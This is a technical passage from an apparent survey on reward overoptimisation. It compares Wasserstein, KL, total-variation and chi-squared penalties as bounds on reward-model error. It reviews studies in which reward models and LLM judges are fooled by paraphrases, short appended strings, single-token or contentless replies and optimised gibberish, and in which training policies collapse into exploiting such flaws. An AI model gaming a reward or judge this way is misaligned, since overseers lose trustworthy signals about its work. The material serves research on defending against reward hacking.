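where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and B_t is the relaxed distance between the coverage distribution and what the policies do at step t, taking whichever of the two policies is further away. The constant L needs some care. The theorem describes it as the Lipschitz constant of the original rewards, but the proof applies the inequality to rewards rescaled to a standard size, so L has to be the constant of those. Otherwise, halving both rewards would halve the regret but divide the second term by four.

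In the proof, the error can also have a Lipschitz constant as large as 2L, the sum of the two rewards' constants. This bound limits regret, but it can't establish a useful range for a penalty. Gleave and colleagues don't claim that learned rewards are smooth in practice. They assume smoothness "to rule out this pathological case", in which a policy follows a line of zero area.

### A distance penalty for best-of-n sampling

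Jinnai and colleagues came to the Wasserstein distance from a method for choosing among sampled texts. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws several responses and keeps the one that is most similar, on average, to the rest. It needs no reward model. Their method, MBR-BoN, combines it with best-of-n sampling and keeps the response y with the highest value of

r(y) − β · (average distance from y to the n samples).

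The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The method is plain best-of-n when β = 0, and it picks the most central response regardless of reward when β is very large.

Jinnai and colleagues show that this average is a Wasserstein distance. A policy that always writes y puts all its probability on y, and there is only one way to spread that probability over the n samples. The average distance it moves is the average distance from y to the samples.

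KL divergence works poorly as a penalty in this setting. For a policy that always writes y, it equals log(1/π0(y)), which is large for any long response because each added token lowers the probability of the whole text. Jinnai and colleagues found values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to one question about Broadway actors. A KL penalty on the choice among such samples therefore partly penalises length.

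They tested MBR-BoN on general instructions and on two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three reward models each served as the proxy, and a stronger one, Eurus, served as the gold reward. The proxies correlated weakly with Eurus, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40 on the general instructions. In most settings MBR-BoN got a higher gold reward and a lower proxy reward than best-of-n, as a defence against overoptimisation should. Models trained further with MBR-BoN's selections as the preferred examples also scored higher on the gold reward than models trained on best-of-n selections.

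Jinnai and colleagues also used the gold reward to set the strength of the penalty, β. They chose β separately for each proxy and dataset by its gold score on development prompts, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20. As few as 10 prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-n, but the method still relies on some access to the true reward and not on a known limit to the error's slope. Central responses may also be better for reasons unrelated to reward error, since minimum Bayes risk decoding improves text in tasks that involve no reward model.

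### The penalty as a game against an adversary

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, supplied the missing assumption. They read a penalty on the policy as preparation for an opponent who alters the reward. The developer picks a policy π, and the opponent then picks a perturbation Δ to make the result as bad as possible. Their theorem for the Wasserstein penalty states that maximising E_π[r] − β · W1(π, π0) is the same as solving

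max over π of min over Δ of {E_π[r − βΔ] + β · E_π0[Δ]},

where the opponent may use any Δ with |Δ(y) − Δ(y′)| ≤ d(y, y′) for every pair of responses. This follows from duality: W1 is a maximum over such functions, so subtracting it produces a minimum over them.

Setting e = βΔ turns the game into one about reward error, in which the opponent may choose any error e with a Lipschitz constant of at most β. Because of the second term, adding a constant to e again changes nothing. Subtracting the reference policy's average proxy reward, which doesn't depend on π, leaves the true gain under the worst allowed error. The penalised gain is therefore the lowest true gain that any allowed error can produce, which makes it a tight lower bound.

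In the example, the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a penalised gain of 0.33 when β = 0.3. The opponent produces this result by choosing errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.9, which increase at the maximum permitted rate. The average error then rises by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and subtracting this from the proxy gain of 0.60 leaves 0.33. Choosing β = 0.3 therefore guards against every error that changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance, but not against steeper errors.

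The KL penalty has a similar reading, which Ichihara and colleagues take from earlier work by Brekelmans and co-authors, but its opponent has different powers. There the error must satisfy

Σ π0(y) exp(e(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The KL penalty allows for an error of up to β log(1/p) on a response with probability p under the reference policy. With β = 0.5 and p equal to one in a million, that is about 6.9 points, even if the response is a close paraphrase of a common one. The KL penalty therefore allows for large errors on rare responses, while the Wasserstein penalty allows for them on responses that are far from common ones. Anyone who believes that reward models treat paraphrases alike has a reason to prefer the Wasserstein penalty.

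The policy can choose only among the responses sampled for a prompt, so the theorem requires the Lipschitz condition to hold only among those. For 128 responses, that means 8,128 pairs. The proof also requires the triangle inequality, which the cosine distance in the experiments can violate. In that case the penalty may exceed the worst case, and the guarantee still holds but is no longer exact.

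The theorem covers policies that choose at random among the samples, but MBR-BoN always picks a single response, so Ichihara and colleagues built a stochastic version. They compared it with the deterministic version, KL penalties, and a much simpler rule that subtracts β divided by the response's length, which favours longer answers. In 15 settings (three datasets with five proxies each), they counted how often each method's choice beat that of plain best-of-n according to Eurus, counting a tie as half a win.

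| Method | Lowest win rate in any setting | Highest win rate in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein penalty, deterministic | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Wasserstein penalty, stochastic | 49.5% | 51.2% |
| Length rule | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| KL penalty, deterministic | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty, stochastic | 1.4% | 42.3% |
| Most central response, no proxy | 6.1% | 57.4% |

The stochastic version, which the theorem covers, hardly differs from best-of-n. In 5 of the 15 settings, the best β on the development prompts was 0.0001, the smallest value tried. Ichihara and colleagues saw its performance fall as β grew and attribute this to the larger errors that the opponent may then use. A more mechanical explanation is that once β exceeds the steepest slope of the proxy reward, the best stochastic policy is the reference policy, which picks one of the samples at random. Random picks beat best-of-n as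 rarely as 0.8% of the time. The deterministic version cannot pick at random, so for such β it chooses the most central response, which is usually better.

The deterministic version's largest gain came on harmlessness prompts with a proxy whose rank correlation with Eurus was only 0.09. Ignoring that proxy and taking the most central response won 57.4% of the time, and even a random pick won 52.7%. With the most accurate proxy, whose correlation was between 0.60 and 0.75, the penalty gained nothing on any dataset. The length rule did better than the deterministic Wasserstein penalty in 9 of the 15 settings and worse in 5. These results support using some counterweight to a weak proxy, but they give little support to the idea that it works because errors are smooth, since the length rule doesn't use the distance between responses.

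Ichihara and colleagues did not analyse whether the errors satisfy the conditions of their theorems and leave this to future work. Their experiment already contained most of what a check would need, namely proxy and gold scores for the same sampled responses and an embedding of each response. They would also have had to put the two scores on a common scale, because the error is the difference between them.

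### A Wasserstein penalty during training

Na and colleagues' method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization, applies the Wasserstein distance token by token while training the policy. At each position in a response, the policy and the reference policy both assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The cost C(i, j) of moving probability from token i to token j is the straight-line distance between the tokens' fixed embeddings from the starting model. The penalty for a response is the sum of the Wasserstein distances between the two sets of probabilities at every position. The bound instead uses a distance between whole responses.

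Finding the cheapest transport plan exactly at every position would take too long. Na and colleagues therefore favour plans that spread probability out, and minimise

Σ P(i, j) C(i, j) − H(P)/λ.

Here P(i, j) is the amount that goes from i to j, and H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan is more spread out. As λ grows, the result approaches the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and they set λ to 100. The extra term gives the best plan a convenient form:

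P(i, j) = u_i · exp(−λ C(i, j)) · v_j.

Only the factors u and v are unknown. To find them, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm rescales the rows to add up to the new policy's probabilities, then rescales the columns to add up to the reference policy's, and repeats. Na and colleagues allowed 10 rounds for a summarisation task and 50 for dialogue. With only 5 rounds on summarisation, their model's win rate against KL training fell from 0.608 to 0.328.

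The row factors then give each token i a potential φ_i = (log u_i)/λ, which plays the same role as a price in the trader's problem. The potential is high when the new policy gives the token more probability than similar tokens can supply. Each time the policy writes a token, training subtracts β times its potential from the reward, and PPO otherwise runs as usual. This formula follows from the paper's derivation, but the paper's proposition and algorithm both put a minus sign in front of it. With that sign, training would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The experiments probably used the right sign, since the measured penalties rise together with the KL penalties.

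Na and colleagues describe the new objective as equal to the original one up to a constant. This is true for the choice of the next token after a given text, at least for the direction of each update. But the term they call constant depends on the text so far, which the policy also generated, so the two objectives are not equivalent for whole responses.

To reduce computation, the method stores transport costs only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other moves as impossible. At each position it keeps the 128 most probable tokens from each policy, plus the token written, and pools the remaining probability into one dummy token. With these shortcuts, training takes only 2.5% longer than with KL, but peak memory use rises from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

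A more direct method would train a second neural network, a *critic*, to act as the slowly changing function in Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Wu, Tucker and Nachum tried a penalty of this type in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where an agent learns from recorded actions and has to stay near them because its value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. They found no clear advantage over other measures of closeness. Na and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments a critic regularised the language model too weakly and led to worse performance. This may be because, by duality, a critic that respects the Lipschitz limit but has not found the best function underestimates W1, which makes the policy look closer to the reference than it is.

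The main comparison used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with each of several penalties, and GPT-4o chose between the resulting models' answers. Against KL training, the Wasserstein penalty had a win rate of 0.608 on summaries and 0.616 on dialogue. Each figure comes from five rounds of 50 prompts, with a reported spread of 0.03 to 0.04. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence reached 0.540 on summaries but only 0.344 on dialogue. The Wasserstein penalty's win rate against KL was lower with other models, at 0.532 for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma on summaries and 0.560 for a small Qwen model on dialogue.

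The Wasserstein and KL penalties were closely related during training on summaries. Na and colleagues scaled each by its chosen β, put both on a common range, and found a correlation of 0.917. The fitted line had a slope of 0.579, so the Wasserstein penalty grew more slowly. A weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the better results, because the search over β also included weaker KL penalties. The Wasserstein penalty followed meaning more closely than KL did. Its correlation with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.216 on summaries and 0.175 on dialogue, compared with 0.173 and 0.017 for KL (with signs reversed, so that a positive value means a smaller penalty goes with greater similarity). All four correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 5% of the variation.

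Na and colleagues state no bound on reward error and assume nothing about its slope. They also do not track the proxy against a gold reward during training, so their win rates measure which finished model a judge preferred, not whether the penalty delayed or reduced overoptimisation. They conjecture that the results are better partly because the penalty takes meaning into account.

Their experiment on programming problems gives some reason to doubt that smooth reward error explains the Wasserstein penalty's advantage over KL. It used no learned reward model. A program earned −1 if it failed to compile, −0.6 if it crashed, and otherwise between −0.3 and 1 according to the share of tests it passed. One wrong character can change this reward from 1 to −1, so the reward is far from smooth. There is also little reward error to guard against, because the final evaluation likewise counts programs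 that pass their tests. The Wasserstein penalty still did slightly better than KL, solving 8.79% of 5,000 test problems at the first attempt compared with 8.32%.

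## The view that learned reward models are too steep for the bound

The rewards in that programming experiment were steep by design. The case against the Lipschitz assumption is that learned reward models are also steep, at least in places, and that training under a Wasserstein penalty leads the policy to those places. Even if the reward error changes slowly between almost all pairs of similar responses, the policy can end up writing mainly responses from the few pairs where the error changes quickly.

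### Where the penalty lets probability move

The rule for the best policy under a Wasserstein penalty, which picks a destination y′ for the probability at each response y, also gives the best value that any policy can reach:

max over π of {E_π[r] − β · W1(π, π0)} = E_π0[max over y′ of (r(y′) − β · d(y, y′))].

Leaving the probability at y contributes r(y), so moving it pays only if some y′ satisfies

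r(y′) − r(y) > β · d(y, y′).

Probability therefore moves wherever the proxy reward rises faster than β per unit of distance, and otherwise stays where it is. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) derived this rule for agents with a finite set of actions, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022) gave a version for continuous actions.

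A Wasserstein limit lets an agent switch between similar actions more easily than a KL limit does, which is what a designer wants when the reward is right. Song and colleagues show this in a small grid world where moving left and moving right count as similar actions. Under a Wasserstein limit, their agent could switch from left to right in several places in one update, whereas a KL limit of the same size allowed the switch in only one place. The Wasserstein agent found the best policy sooner. They also prove that such updates never make the policy worse if the agent knows exactly how good each action is. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the agent's estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. This term depends on the largest error, and keeping the policy close to its starting point does not shrink it.

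Suppose that moving from y to y′ lowers the true reward. The best policy makes this move only if the proxy rises by at least β · d(y, y′), and because e = r − r*, the error then rises by even more. The certificate assumes that the error never rises this steeply, but where it does, a harmful move can increase the objective. Some steep errors do not create this risk. If the true reward drops sharply between two similar responses while the proxy stays flat, the policy gains nothing by moving. The risk arises where the proxy rises sharply without a similar rise in true reward.

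The formula also shows that if one response scores h points above otherwise flat surroundings, all the probability within a distance h/β moves to it. This happens however rarely the reference policy produces that response, because the reference probabilities weight only the starting points y, and the maximum runs over every possible destination y′.

### A spike next to ordinary responses

Suppose that the reference policy almost always writes responses with a reward error of 0. At a distance of 0.05 from them lies one response with an error of 10, which the reference policy writes once in a million times. If training raises its probability to 0.2, almost 0.2 of the probability has moved a distance of 0.05, so

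W1 ≈ 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

The average error has risen by 0.2 × 10 = 2.

A developer who has compared many ordinary responses might assume that L is 5. The bound then limits the rise in average error to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is 40 times too low. The real Lipschitz constant is 10 / 0.05 = 200, which gives the correct bound of 2. The theorem is sound, but the developer would need to find the one-in-a-million response to learn the right constant.

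Suppose the spike's proxy reward is 6 points above its neighbours' and its true reward is 4 points below. When the spike's probability reaches 0.2, the proxy reward has risen by 1.2 and the true reward has fallen by 0.8. With β = 5, the penalty is only 0.05, which leaves a penalised gain of 1.15. If L were 5, the true reward would have risen by at least 1.15.

Training would not stop at 0.2 either. Moving all the probability to the spike adds a penalty of 0.25 but raises the proxy reward by 6, so the best policy under this objective always writes the spike, and the true reward falls by 4. The same happens for every β below 6 / 0.05 = 120, and a β large enough to prevent it would also block every useful change with a gentler slope. A fixed limit on distance does not help much, since even W1 ≤ 0.01 lets the spike's probability reach 0.2, which makes the response 200,000 times more probable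 than it was. Unlike W1, a penalty on probability ratios would reflect that increase.

### Which failures count as evidence

Many published examples show reward models giving high scores to bad responses, but only some are evidence of spikes. An error of 10 at a distance of 0.05 from ordinary text requires L to be at least 200, while the same error at a distance of 100 is compatible with an L of 0.1. The distant response may be just as bad, but the bound allows for it because L · W1 grows with the distance a policy must move to reach it.

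The evidence must also be about the reward error, not just the score. If an edit leaves the quality of a response unchanged, any change in its score is a change in reward error. But if the edit changes the quality, the score should change too, and a steep proxy may be correct.

Edits that preserve quality can test whether a useful penalty exists. Between a response and its edited version, the proxy and the error have the same slope because the true reward doesn't change. A penalty can certify improvement and still allow some improvement only if Lip(e) < Lip(r), so the proxy must rise faster for some real improvement than it does for any edit that preserves quality.

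### Rewording, typos and changes of format

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten reward models on small edits. They started from RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and altered it in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some edits follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors, and the rest target code, mathematics and safety. All ten models ranked near the top of RewardBench. Seven give each response a score, and three choose between two responses.

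The table shows how often three of the scoring models preferred the better response before and after six of the edits. Guessing would give 50%.

| Edit | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
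| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |
| Misleading comments added to code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |

The models are robust to some edits but not others, and their weaknesses differ. The format swap uses an accidental pattern in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always presents its final answer in one layout and the incorrect solution in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the layouts, correct solutions scored lower and incorrect ones higher, so the models had partly been scoring the layout.

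A reversed preference gives a lower bound on a reward model's slope if the edit is known to be within a certain distance. If the better response led by g points before the edit and trails after it, the two scores together moved by more than g, so at least one of them moved by more than g/2. For three of the edits, Wu and colleagues accepted only altered texts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the originals, which is a cosine distance of at most 0.3. One of these edits, repeated translation into Spanish and back, lowered the accuracy of the larger Skywork model from 83% to 70%. If the lead in one of the reversed pairs was 2 points, at least one score changed by more than 1 point within a distance of 0.3, a slope above 3.3. Accuracy can also miss large score changes, because two scores that shift together keep their order. Some edits barely affected accuracy but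 still changed the scores a great deal.

These results count against the assumption, but they do not measure L. The bound compares responses to the same prompt, and eight of the 28 edits change only the prompt. Most of the others change both the prompt and the responses. The code edits and the format swap are cleaner tests because they change only the responses. But a person might reasonably mark down code with misleading comments, so part of the drop in its score may be deserved. The study also compared scores after mapping them to the range from 0 to 1, and it did not divide the changes by distances. It does show that an edit with little or no effect on quality can move a score by as much as a real difference in quality does, which makes it doubtful that Lip(e) is below Lip(r).

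Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to treat paraphrases alike. Their training data gives each response y a human rating s, and a language model supplied a paraphrase ỹ. Training then minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy before edits, ordinary training | Accuracy before edits, consistency training | Drop after edits, ordinary | Drop after edits, consistency |
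|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

Although the training used only paraphrases, it also reduced the drop from other edits. On difficult chat prompts, the average drop from other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrases hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the consistent model's choices in up to 59% of cases. Steepness therefore depends partly on how developers train reward models. But the extra term reduces the average change over sampled paraphrases, and a few large changes can remain even when that average is low.

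### Short strings and automated judges

In many training runs, the proxy is a language model that judges each response to a question, usually against a reference answer. Its verdict of "yes" or "no" becomes a reward of 1 or 0. This reward changes abruptly, but so does correctness, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. The proxy's error is steep wherever the verdict changes without a change in correctness.

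Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested this directly by adding short strings to the end of incorrect solutions. A search had selected strings of one to seven tokens that look natural to a language model. The solutions remained wrong, so each verdict that changed to "yes" was a reward error of 1 produced by a small edit. On average, the strings changed the verdict in 58.1% of cases for Omni-Judge and 27.5% for a small Llama model. The rate was at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families, and two specialised judges never changed their verdict. The same kind of string also led a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which scores from 1 to 5, to give high scores more often. With the strings, it gave 4 or more in 80.9% of cases built on the worse responses in RewardBench, compared with 37.7% without them.

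The paper's most striking figures come from a different test, in which a string replaced the whole response. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string from a large pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems. For a policy that normally writes full solutions, this replacement is a large change under a distance that counts changed words. The lower rates from the first test are therefore better evidence of steep error.

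Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also replaced whole answers, using ten replies without content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On average across these replies and five datasets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model accepted 80.6% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 12.4%. Comparing the replies with each other bears more directly on slope. On one mathematics dataset, a judge called General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of problems and a full stop on 1.3%. Both replies are worthless and differ by a single character, so the judge's error changed by 1 between neighbouring replies on at least 65% of the problems.

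Other errors in the same study varied less sharply between similar replies. GPT-4o wrongly accepted one stock phrase on 21.1% of school arithmetic problems and a near-synonym on 16.1%. Retraining also removed most of the weakness in a 7-billion-parameter judge. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, marked as wrong answers, to its training data, and its average rate of false acceptance fell to 0.1%, even though the new data did not include the ten test replies.

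Newer judges are not uniformly better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen judges released in 2026 on 14 types of contentless reply. One judge accepted each type on at most 1.5% of problems. The other accepted a single-symbol reply on 84.7% of problems, but each of the other types on at most about 3%. An isolated failure like this is easy to miss in testing.

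A change of one token can also move an ordinary reward model's score a long way, but this is weaker evidence. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. One model's scores ranged from about 4.6 for "LOVE" to below −9.6 for some slurs and violent terms, a difference of more than 14 points from one substitution. This shows that the proxy is steep, but its error may hardly be, because the answers differ enormously in quality. Five variants of "love" that differ in capitals or spacing scored within 0.3 of each other, but all five come from the list of top answers, which would exclude any variant that scored badly.

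Christian and colleagues also found that reward models with similar training often disagreed about the same words, and such disagreement reveals error. If two reward models measure the same true reward in the same units, then r1 − r2 = e1 − e2, because the true reward cancels. If replacing one word raises the first score by 6 points more than the second, at least one model's error has changed by 3 points or more. Researchers could use this to find lower limits on L without knowing the true reward, although they would not know which model's error had changed that much.

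### High scores for gibberish

The most extreme scores come from text that no ordinary policy would write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. On this model, GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48, while gibberish from two versions of the search averaged +33.64 and +43.78. Respectively, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish texts scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On a related Qwen reward model, the gibberish averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5. Random tokens scored −3.42 on the Skywork model, so it does not give high scores to gibberish in general. The search used no KL penalty, and it began far from normal language because it worked on a scrambled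 version of the policy's text.

These errors are very large, but they need not be steep. If d counts changed tokens, turning an ordinary answer into one of these texts means changing about 2,000 tokens. With β = 0.02 per token, the penalty would be about 40 points and the gain in proxy reward only 16 or 26, so the policy would not make the change. An edit that changed 20 tokens and gained 1 point would have a penalty of 0.4, so it would still be worthwhile. A modest Wasserstein penalty could therefore prevent the gibberish while still allowing some improvement.

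One detail of the study does suggest steepness. Zhang and colleagues truncated the texts from one version of the search at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated text. The mean score was about +7 for the first 1,792 tokens and above +30 for the full 2,048. The last 256 tokens were gibberish like the rest and didn't improve the texts, so the error rose by about 23 points, or 0.09 per token on average. A single token might account for much of the rise, because they didn't score the texts at any length between those two.

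The verdict also depends on having a metric that can assign large distances to very different texts. The cosine distance that Jinnai and colleagues used never exceeds 2. In the first version, optimised gibberish scored 37 points more than random gibberish, though both are worthless. With this distance, L would have to be at least 18.5, so even an error far from normal text would count as steep.

### Whether training ever reaches a spike

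Defenders of the assumption can accept that spikes exist but reply that training may never sample the responses where they occur, in which case those responses would never be rewarded. For a model that generates images, *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) reports that steep changes in reward were "exceedingly rare" among sampled steps, although those samples came from the model before any training against the reward. In a typical run that samples 256 responses per step for 300 steps, a one-in-a-million response has about a 7% chance of appearing, unless training makes it more probable.

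Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and checked for the 14 types of contentless reply. These made up only 19 of 174,760 responses before training, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. The researchers then added such replies to the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to write them. After this change, 12 of 21 runs on hard problems ended in exploitation.

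For each type of reply they had calculated its *exposure* before training, which is the number of rewards it should earn per step:

exposure = responses per step × probability of the reply × rate at which the judge accepts it.

In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 runs. The policy did not learn to exploit any type with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. The spike in the example would have an exposure of at most 256 × 0.000001 = 0.000256, which is 7,500 times lower than 1.92.

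Rarity does not always stop a policy from finding outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues first noticed the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed into short stock opening phrases that nobody had planted. Li and colleagues also gave the policy no such phrases, yet 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into wrong outputs that the judge accepted. No runs collapsed this way after retraining had made the judge more robust. Exposure can also change during training. In follow-up runs where Lyu and colleagues planted only two types of reply, a type with an initial exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 sometimes replaced the type that had dominated first, because the judge accepted it more often. Starting this process took little bad data, as the planted replies made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples in those runs.

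When a policy is protected because bad replies are rare, the Wasserstein distance does not provide that protection. The control runs of Lyu and colleagues had no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and they avoided the bad replies because the model hardly ever sampled them. The formula for the best penalised policy includes every response, however rare. A developer who relies on the policy not finding spikes is therefore relying on training to stop before it reaches the optimum of its objective.

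## The view that a guarantee should not rest on smoothness

A guarantee can account for rarity directly by measuring how much more probable training has made each response, instead of how far it has moved probability between responses. Such bounds need no distance between responses, so they hold however abruptly the error changes. They rely on other facts about the error, such as its range or its variance under the reference policy. The argument for them is that developers are more likely to know these facts than the maximum rate at which the error changes between any two responses.

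### Total variation and the range of the error

The simplest of these bounds is a special case of the Wasserstein one. If any two different responses lie at distance 1, W1 is the total variation distance, and the slope between two responses is the difference between their errors. The Lipschitz constant is then the range of the error, R, and

|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ R · TV(π, π0).

This holds for any bounded error, including one with spikes. If training raises the probability of a spike with an error of 10 from one in a million to 0.2, R is 10 and the total variation distance is 0.2. The bound is their product, 2, which is exactly how much the average error rises.

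To compare this bound with the Wasserstein bound under another ground metric, note that some cheapest transport plan leaves in place all the probability that the two policies share. (By the triangle inequality, moving it never saves anything.) The amount that does move is the total variation distance. If it travels a distance D on average, then W1 = D · TV, and L · W1 is smaller than R · TV exactly when

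D < R / L.

The ratio R / L is the distance over which an error rising at its steepest slope would cross its whole range. In the three-response example, R is 0.5 and L is 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5. Probability moves further than that, a distance of 3 from A to C, so the total variation bound is tighter. It is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which equals the actual rise, while the Wasserstein bound is 0.18. For the spike, R / L is 10 / 200 = 0.05, exactly the distance that probability moves, so the two bounds are equal.

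A developer who knows both constants can combine them by measuring distance as the smaller of L · d and R. This is still a metric, and the errors at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. W1 computed with this metric therefore bounds the rise in average error, and it is never larger than either of the other two bounds.

A developer who has never seen the spike will underestimate R as easily as L. But the developer can sometimes limit R by design. If the proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, as they do when a judge answers yes or no to a factual question, R is at most 2.

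Even so, a limit on R does not guarantee a useful penalty. Under this metric, the condition Lip(e) ≤ β < Lip(r) requires the error to have a smaller range than the proxy. A yes-or-no proxy has a range of at most 1. If one answer to a prompt is wrongly accepted and another is judged correctly, the error has a range of 1. A single false acceptance can therefore leave no β that satisfies the condition for that prompt.

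### KL and Pinsker's inequality

Developers usually track KL, and Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation: TV ≤ √(KL/2). Hence

|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ R · √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, published in September 2026, states this bound with KL averaged over prompts and assumes the error stays within one interval across all prompts and responses. As with the Wasserstein bound, only differences in error among responses to the same prompt matter.

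The bound is useful only for small changes. Once KL exceeds 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), √(KL/2) is greater than 1 and the bound exceeds the range. In the experiments of Wang, Liu and Blanchet, held-out reward peaked at a KL of 27 with PPO and 39 with GRPO, so the bound had stopped being informative long before overoptimisation set in. For the spike,

KL ≈ 0.2 · log(200,000) + 0.8 · log(0.8) ≈ 2.26,

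and the bound is 10.6, more than the range of 10.

A larger KL also doesn't always mean more damage. *Optimizing the Score* gives an example with three equally likely outputs, where the proxy overrates the second by 1 and is right about the others. Changing the probabilities to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) gives a KL of 0.280 but lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) gives a KL of only 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.40. W1 has the same limitation, because no distance between policies depends on which responses the proxy overrates.

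Much of the looseness in the spike example comes from Pinsker's inequality, not from KL. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which Wang and colleagues apply to the size of the reward error, uses the whole distribution of errors under the reference policy. For every λ > 0,

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π0) + log E_π0[exp(λe)]) / λ.

With λ = 1.24, this gives a limit of 2.0 for the spike, which is exact. But to use it, a developer must know how often large errors occur under the reference policy, including errors too rare to appear in a sample.

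### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)².

It leads to a bound in one step. The change in average error equals the sum of π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y) − 1) · (e(y) − E_π0[e]) over all responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ √(Var_π0(e) · χ²(π ‖ π0)).

For the spike, the variance is 0.0001 and the chi-squared divergence is about 40,000, so the bound is 2.0.

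KL averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response has become more probable, while chi-squared is the average of the factor itself, minus 1. For the spike, the factor is 200,000 and its logarithm is only 12.2. Limiting KL to 1 lets the spike's probability reach about 0.095, which raises the average error by 0.95, whereas limiting chi-squared to 1 keeps the probability to about 0.001 and the rise in average error to 0.01. The chi-squared limit gives this protection even if the developer does not know that the spike exists.

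Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn chi-squared into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. If σ_r and σ_* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy, then

(true gain) / σ_* ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain) / σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(π ‖ π0))].

One way to prove this is to divide each reward by its standard deviation, so that the two do not need to share a unit, and then subtract ρ times the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², and the chi-squared bound limits how far its average can change.

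The theorem suggests maximising E_π[r] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_r √(1 − ρ²). Applying the chi-squared bound to r itself shows that the proxy gain is at most σ_r √χ², so a penalty that certifies improvement and permits some must satisfy

σ_r √(1 − ρ²) ≤ λ < σ_r.

Because ρ is positive, this window is never empty. For a single prompt and a policy that can take any form, every λ in the window permits some improvement. It is enough to make each response slightly more or less probable, in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. The certified improvement may be tiny, and Laidlaw and colleagues caution that their theorem does not guarantee improvement in general.

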